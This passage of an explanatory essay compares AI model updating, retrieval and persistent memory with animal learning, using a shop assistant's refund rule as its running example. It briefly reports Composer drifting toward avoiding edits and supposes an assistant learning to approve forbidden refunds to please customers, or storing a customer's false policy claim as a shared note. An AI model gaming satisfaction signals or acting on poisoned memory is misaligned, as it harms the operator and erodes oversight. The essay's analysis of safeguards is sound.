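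In-cell learning solves only part of this problem. The released file stays the same, so an auditor can check which certified model an operator started from, and the operator can always return to it. But the running model uses different weights and behaves differently. The 8-billion-weight model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation of a text, fell by 13.7 points over the six-task sequence, including 8.2 points after the first task. The researchers state explicitly that the original validation does not transfer to the updated model.

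So an operator has to test the model again after each update, and more frequent updates leave less time for thorough testing. Cursor runs automated tests on each new version of Composer, which is feasible every five hours, while a safety review that takes people two weeks is not. Automated tests also cover only what their designers thought to measure. Cursor monitored how often Composer edited code, which is how it discovered that the model was increasingly avoiding edits.

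Learning can also make an animal less predictable, but the animal's learning mechanism has undergone natural selection over many generations, in conditions fairly close to those the animal will meet. Nobody has tested a method of updating language models for nearly as long, so for now each updated model needs its own check.

### The shop fine-tunes its assistant

If the shop trains the assistant only on the sentence "The refund period is 14 days," the assistant may learn to recite it but still give the wrong answer about a kettle ordered on May 20, to which the old period applies. The shop would do better to train it on varied examples with order dates before and after June 1. The examples should also include questions about delivery, so that training doesn't change the delivery promise to 14 days too.

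If this works, the assistant gets both kettle cases and the delivery promise right, even in a new conversation with a different customer and no notice in the context. The information stays in the weights until further training changes it. Fine-tuning therefore lasts far longer than in-context learning, though judging by the zorvathine results, it is less reliable.

A customer can't change the weights by typing that the refund period is now 90 days, because the shop chose the training examples. The shop would weaken this protection if it retrained the assistant on customers' reactions, as Cursor has done. Customers like refunds, so rewarding the assistant when they seem satisfied could gradually teach it to approve refunds that the rules forbid.

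Suppose the shop changes the period again in September, to 21 days. It could train the June model further, but each extra round risks damaging what the model learned in earlier rounds. Going back to the original release and training it on all the current rules together would probably be safer, since models in both the zorvathine and in-cell studies lost a good deal when they were trained on facts one after another. The shop would then have to repeat its tests, even though only one number had changed.

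## Retrieval and persistent memory: information kept outside the model, 2020 to 2026

The shop could also leave the model's weights unchanged and keep its refund rule in a file that staff can edit. When a customer asks about a return, the system finds the rule and adds it to the model's context. Patrick Lewis and colleagues gave this method its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation, in 2020. Companies have since built systems that write such files themselves from earlier conversations, which makes them much more like an animal that learns.

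### Finding the right passage

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits the shop's documents into short passages. A separate neural network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a customer writes in, the system embeds her question the same way, finds the few passages with the closest embeddings and inserts them into the context. The model then uses them like any other text in the context.

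A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity between the question's list *q* and a passage's list *p*:

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

To get *q* · *p*, the computer multiplies the entries in matching positions and adds the products. The length ‖*q*‖ is the square root of the sum of *q*'s squared entries. Two lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose a customer asks about returning the kettle she ordered on June 3, and her question has the embedding (2, 1, 2), which has length √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3.

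| Passage | Embedding | Length | *q* · *p* | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule: 14 days for orders from June 1, 30 days for earlier orders | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 20 | 20/21 = 0.95 |
| Old web page: 30 days | (7, 4, 4) | 9 | 26 | 26/27 = 0.96 |
| Delivery promise: within 30 days | (1, 8, 4) | 9 | 18 | 18/27 = 0.67 |

The search correctly ranks the delivery promise last, but it ranks the old page slightly above the new rule. If the system inserts only the best match, the model gets a rule that doesn't apply to this order. Similarity depends on what a passage is about, not on whether it is still true, so the shop has to remove the old page or make the search account for dates.

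Splitting text into passages can cause errors too. If "14 days" ends up in one passage and "for orders placed from June 1" in the next, the system may retrieve the first without the second.

### A notice board or a memory

A persistent memory uses the same kind of search on notes the system has made itself. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which software extracts important snippets from conversations, stores them, and later puts the most relevant ones into the prompt of a model that otherwise keeps nothing.

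An assistant that searches a file maintained by staff is quite different. It is like a clerk who checks a notice board for each customer. When the notice changes, the clerk's answers change, but the clerk hasn't learned anything that would remain if the board were removed. Within one conversation, the retrieved passage makes the assistant as open as any other text in its context would, but its answers stay the same across conversations only because the file hasn't changed.

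With a persistent memory, what happens in one conversation can change what the system does in another. Two assistants that start with the same weights and empty memories may behave differently after a month with different customers, as an open program should allow.

### ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT got persistent memory in April 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new version in June 2026, explains that the original relied on strong cues, such as a user asking ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The original version missed much of what users mentioned in passing, and its notes went out of date.

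In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that creates memories from a user's past conversations. OpenAI calls this dreaming, but it doesn't train the model's weights, whereas the dreaming phase of the Google research system does. The 2026 version also updates memories as time passes. For example, after a trip to Singapore, it changes a note that the user is going there to say that the user went. Users can read a summary of their memories and correct it.

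AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* reports factual recall of 41.5% for the 2024 version of ChatGPT's memory, 67.9% for the 2025 version and 82.8% for the new one. In the kind of test OpenAI describes, a prompt requires a fact about the user from earlier conversations, and the model gets credit if its response uses that fact correctly. For example, a user asks what to buy for an underwater camera without saying which camera it is, and a good answer recommends equipment that fits it.

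The test therefore measures whether ChatGPT can use what it has stored, which is more demanding than checking that a note exists. But OpenAI tested its own product, and its description omits the number of questions and whether the same model answered them for all three versions. If the model also improved between 2024 and 2026, better memory would explain only part of the rise.

Reasoning about time was much harder than recall. According to AI Tool Briefing, the 2024 version scored only 9.4% on questions whose answers depend on how much time has passed. The answer to the shop's refund question also depends on this.

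### What Claude writes down

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a similar process in May for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through tasks. The process reviews an agent's past sessions on a schedule and reorganizes the agent's notes. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, it can read up to 100 sessions, and it writes a new set of notes while leaving the old one intact.

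In its November research, Anthropic noted that Claude must decide what to remember before it knows what comes next. Some of the company's tests used the video game Pokémon Red, in which players earn badges by beating a series of opponents. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the research, gives the results. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, made notes on every battle, item and character. After 10,000 steps it had one badge and 413 files, many of them out of date. Fable 5 kept nine files of strategy, plans and rules that it had checked, and won four badges, while Opus 5.5 finished the game.

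The newer models are also much better players, so the notes don't account for the whole difference. A more informative result is that memory helped a model less when the model was required to record only its failures than when it chose for itself what to record.

In another test, the models answered a series of database questions and could learn from their mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 stored guesses it hadn't verified. Opus 5 was the first to store rules it had verified, along with past answers and warnings about traps. The newer Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 improved markedly with memory.

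A wrong note can be worse than no note. In one Pokémon game, Claude recorded a building's position incorrectly, relied on the note and kept falling into the same trap. The dreaming process then checked the note against the original game log and corrected it, and Claude got through.

Organizing the notes helps in some tasks but not in others. A Korean summary of the research, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), reports that on 25 questions about company documents, Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with both a search tool and a set of linked notes, and 53% with search alone. With so few questions, this difference is suggestive at best. On a task where finding a single document was usually enough, the linked notes gave no clear benefit.

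### Learning on the job at a simulated bank

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem ran a better controlled comparison in *Learning on the Job* (2026). They used a benchmark in which one model acts as a bank's customer service agent and another plays the customer. The agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents and then make the right changes to a database. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times, always in a new conversation, and tried every task once before repeating any.

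All the agents could search the bank's documents. The baseline agent kept nothing between attempts, while the others had a store of notes that started out empty. After each conversation, each of these agents received feedback and wrote down one rule for that kind of situation. In one version, the feedback was only whether the agent had succeeded, and after a failure it could record only what to avoid. In the other, the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The weights stayed the same throughout.

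| Model | Documents only | Notes from success or failure | Notes from corrections | Notes the other model had written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

These success rates are averages over all four attempts, so they understate how much the agents had improved by the last one. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. The baseline agents did not improve. Only the notes carried over from one attempt to the next, so they almost certainly caused the improvement.

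Corrections give the agent the answer to a task it is about to see again, but Mistral Large still failed about three-quarters of the tasks on its fourth attempt. A good note doesn't help if the agent doesn't search for it or can't carry out what it describes.

Learning only from success or failure produced a smaller gain than learning from corrections, but it is closer to what an animal does. Garcia's rats learned only that illness had followed a meal, and nobody showed them what to eat instead. The gains also lasted better. After solving a task, the agent solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent that received corrections. This may be because an agent without corrections could build only on solutions within its own abilities.

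Tablan and colleagues argue that the agents learned, and were not just retrieving stored answers to 97 questions. Their reasons are that each note describes a general situation, the simulated customer never behaves in quite the same way twice, and the notes were useful to a different model. The first two reasons are reasonable. The third is weaker, because the other model faced the same 97 tasks, and a list of stored answers would have helped it as well.

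Evidence also suggests that the lessons were narrow. When the agent first tried the later tasks, its store already held notes from most of the earlier ones, yet it did no better than the baseline on first attempts. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each task in the benchmark tends to depend on its own rule. The experiment shows that a frozen model with a store can learn to handle a situation that recurs, but not that it gets better at banking in general. That is enough for an open program, since what a gosling learns about its mother is also narrow.

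All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and each condition ran only once. The feedback was also always correct. A real shop might have to rely on whether customers seem satisfied, which can be misleading because customers can be satisfied with refunds they shouldn't have received.

### One model's notes in another model's hands

For the last column of the table, Tablan and colleagues stopped the models from writing new notes and let each read the notes the other had built from corrections. With Claude's notes, Mistral Large did better than Claude had done without notes. Claude also improved with Mistral's notes, although Mistral had solved only about a quarter as many tasks as Claude when neither had notes.

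The most informative tasks are those that one model had never solved without notes but the other had solved while building its store. On these tasks, borrowed notes raised the success rate from zero to about 31% for both models. The result is firmer for Mistral, which had 49 such tasks, than for Claude, which had seven.

Animals also learn from one another. Mayr cited a new food habit that spread through a troop of Japanese monkeys, and young white-crowned sparrows can learn a song from a live tutor. But each animal has to form its own memory, which takes time and may introduce errors. Any number of models can read the same store at once, and the store can be copied exactly.

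An ant's scent trail is a closer parallel, because it lies outside any individual ant and an ant that has never been to the food can follow it. But those ants inherit a shared response to the scent. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 come from different companies and have different weights, and they can use each other's notes because both learned to read English in pretraining.

The drawback of such easy copying is that a language model may act on whatever its search turns up. A young swamp sparrow, by contrast, hears many species but copies only certain syllables, so its inheritance protects it from learning most wrong songs. Tablan and colleagues cite an earlier study, *MemCollab*, which found that notes from another model can make a model perform worse than it would with no notes, because they include shortcuts that suit only the model that wrote them.

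### Does the model learn, or the system?

Many people who work with these systems would deny that the model learns anything, because storing a memory doesn't change the model. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) explains that when ChatGPT "remembers" that a user is vegetarian, software outside the model has written this down and passes it to each new conversation.

*What is agent memory?* (Downes, 2026), a comment on an article by Bronsdon, contrasts this with human memory. Nothing in a human brain is frozen, and "The model is the memory." People's only separate stores are external objects such as sticky notes, textbooks and alarm clocks. One could easily conclude from this that a memory system only makes a frozen model look as if it adapts.

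The weights don't change, but if they are what the system inherits, that can't settle whether it learns. A gosling learns through imprinting even though its genes stay the same. In Mayr's account, the inheritance stays fixed and experience adds information elsewhere, in the gosling's case to its brain. The assistant's new information goes into an external store, so the disagreement is about whether that store is part of what learns.

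The brain may be less uniform than Downes suggests. *Is Human Memory like RAG?* compares retrieval with the hippocampus, which records experiences quickly. On a widely held view, the brain later replays some of these experiences and gradually incorporates them into the cortex. Still, the hippocampus learns by changing connections between neurons, so Downes is right that the brain is not a frozen network with records stored outside it.

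Mayr's somatic program, which runs in the body without direct control by the DNA, is a useful comparison only up to a point. It shows that an animal's behavior can depend on things in more than one place. His 2004 description, in which information acquired during life supplements the genetic instructions, fits a store of notes quite well. But he was writing about structures inside an animal, and the shop's notes may be on a rented server in another country.

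Mayr's 1961 lecture is more useful here because it treated a breeding pair of birds as one individual with a shared program. If two birds can be one individual for this purpose, so can a model and a database that work together in the same way. *Where It Lives Is Not What It Is* takes a similar view of AI agents, which can adapt through their prompts and files as well as their weights.

A store seems to belong to the system if, in normal use, the system adds to it from experience and relies on it later. ChatGPT's memories and the bank agent's notes meet this condition. The shop's policy file doesn't, because only staff write to it. So the model alone has no open program that lasts between conversations, but the model together with a store it helps to write does.

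Downes's contrast still matters in another way. What a person learns can affect how they perceive and think about almost anything afterwards, but a note affects an answer only when the system retrieves it. After ten thousand conversations, the shop's assistant would have changed only in its notes, and would read a customer's message with the same skill as on its first day.

A memory store can also outlast the model. If the shop replaced Mistral Large with Claude and kept the notes, the assistant would have a new inheritance but still have its old memories. No animal has been in that position, and Mayr's terms don't determine whether the assistant would be the same individual.

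### The shop's assistant keeps notes

Suppose first that the shop relies only on its policy file. On June 1 an employee rewrites the refund passage to include both periods and the date, and removes the old page. If the search finds the passage and the model applies it correctly, the assistant gets both kettle cases right for every customer until someone edits the file again. A customer can't change the file by typing that the period is 90 days.

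Suppose the shop lets the assistant write notes that all its conversations share. A customer insists that the refund period is 90 days, and the assistant saves this as a fact. The next customer with an old kettle may get a refund that the rules forbid. With in-context learning alone, the false claim would have disappeared when the conversation ended. Keeping separate notes for each customer would protect the others, though the assistant might still repeat the claim to the customer who made it.

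Dreaming might not catch the error. Rereading the log of the game could expose Claude's false note about the building because the note contradicted the log. But the customer did say 90 days, so rereading the log of the shop's conversation would only confirm that she said it. To find out that she was wrong, the system has to check the note against the shop's policy file. Tablan and colleagues took a similar precaution by instructing their agent to trust the bank's documents over its own notes whenever they conflicted.

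A true note can also go out of date. The assistant might have correctly recorded in May that customers have 30 days. If the note is still there on June 23, it supports the wrong answer about the kettle ordered on June 3, as do the weights, which favor "30 days" too.

Bronsdon reports a study that measured this danger. After the facts had changed, an agent that added notes but never retired any scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. An agent that retired its outdated notes scored 0.95.

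The shop's assistant, though, has to keep the retired rule rather than delete it, and record which orders it covers, because thirty days is still the right answer for a kettle ordered on May 20.

### Rules for what stays in the store

A note in a database lasts until somebody removes it, so the people who run the system have to set rules for when to delete it. An ant trail needs no such rules because it fades unless ants keep renewing it, so it doesn't long outlast the food.

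Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, explain why such rules are worth their cost. They argue that an operator should evaluate the whole deployed system instead of the model, because a fluent answer can be wrong when the system retrieves stale evidence or the wrong memory. They add up the average cost of a request as

cost = computing + retries + human review + Σ (probability of a failure × damage it does)

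Suppose that answering a refund question takes $0.02 of computing, and that bad notes lead to a wrong $40 refund in 2% of cases. Excluding retries and review, each question costs $0.02 + 0.02 × $40 = $0.82 on average. If checking every note against the policy file adds $0.03 and cuts wrong refunds to 0.1%, the average falls to $0.05 + 0.001 × $40 = $0.09. These figures are invented, but they show that mistakes can cost more than the computing used to produce an answer.

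Savings on refunds could not make up for some failures, such as the assistant storing one customer's home address and revealing it to another. Abbas and colleagues set a hard limit on the probability of such harms, and a separate limit on how much private data a system may keep or send elsewhere. The safest way for the shop to meet both limits is not to store addresses in shared notes.

They also recommend separating what an assistant may write from what it may do. For example, it might be allowed to draft an explanation of a refund but not to issue one without a separate check. A false note about a 90-day period could then still lead the assistant to give a wrong answer, but not to issue a payment on its own.

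Sensible rules for the shop would cover who can add a note, where the information came from, which dates it applies to and when someone has to review it. A customer's preference for email could go straight into that customer's memory store. A claim about refund policy should not become a shared note unless it agrees with the policy file.

Notes stored in a database are easier to inspect than a model's weights. An employee can read the notes and find and delete every mention of "90 days", but usually has to test the model's behavior to find out what fine-tuning has changed.

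But a memory store also revives the problem of outdated test results, even though the weights never change. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that models with memory will accumulate new beliefs and behaviors, and that these may change which goals they in effect pursue. A shop assistant is a much simpler system, but it can drift too. A shop that tested its assistant in June with an empty memory store should test it again in September with the notes it has collected since.
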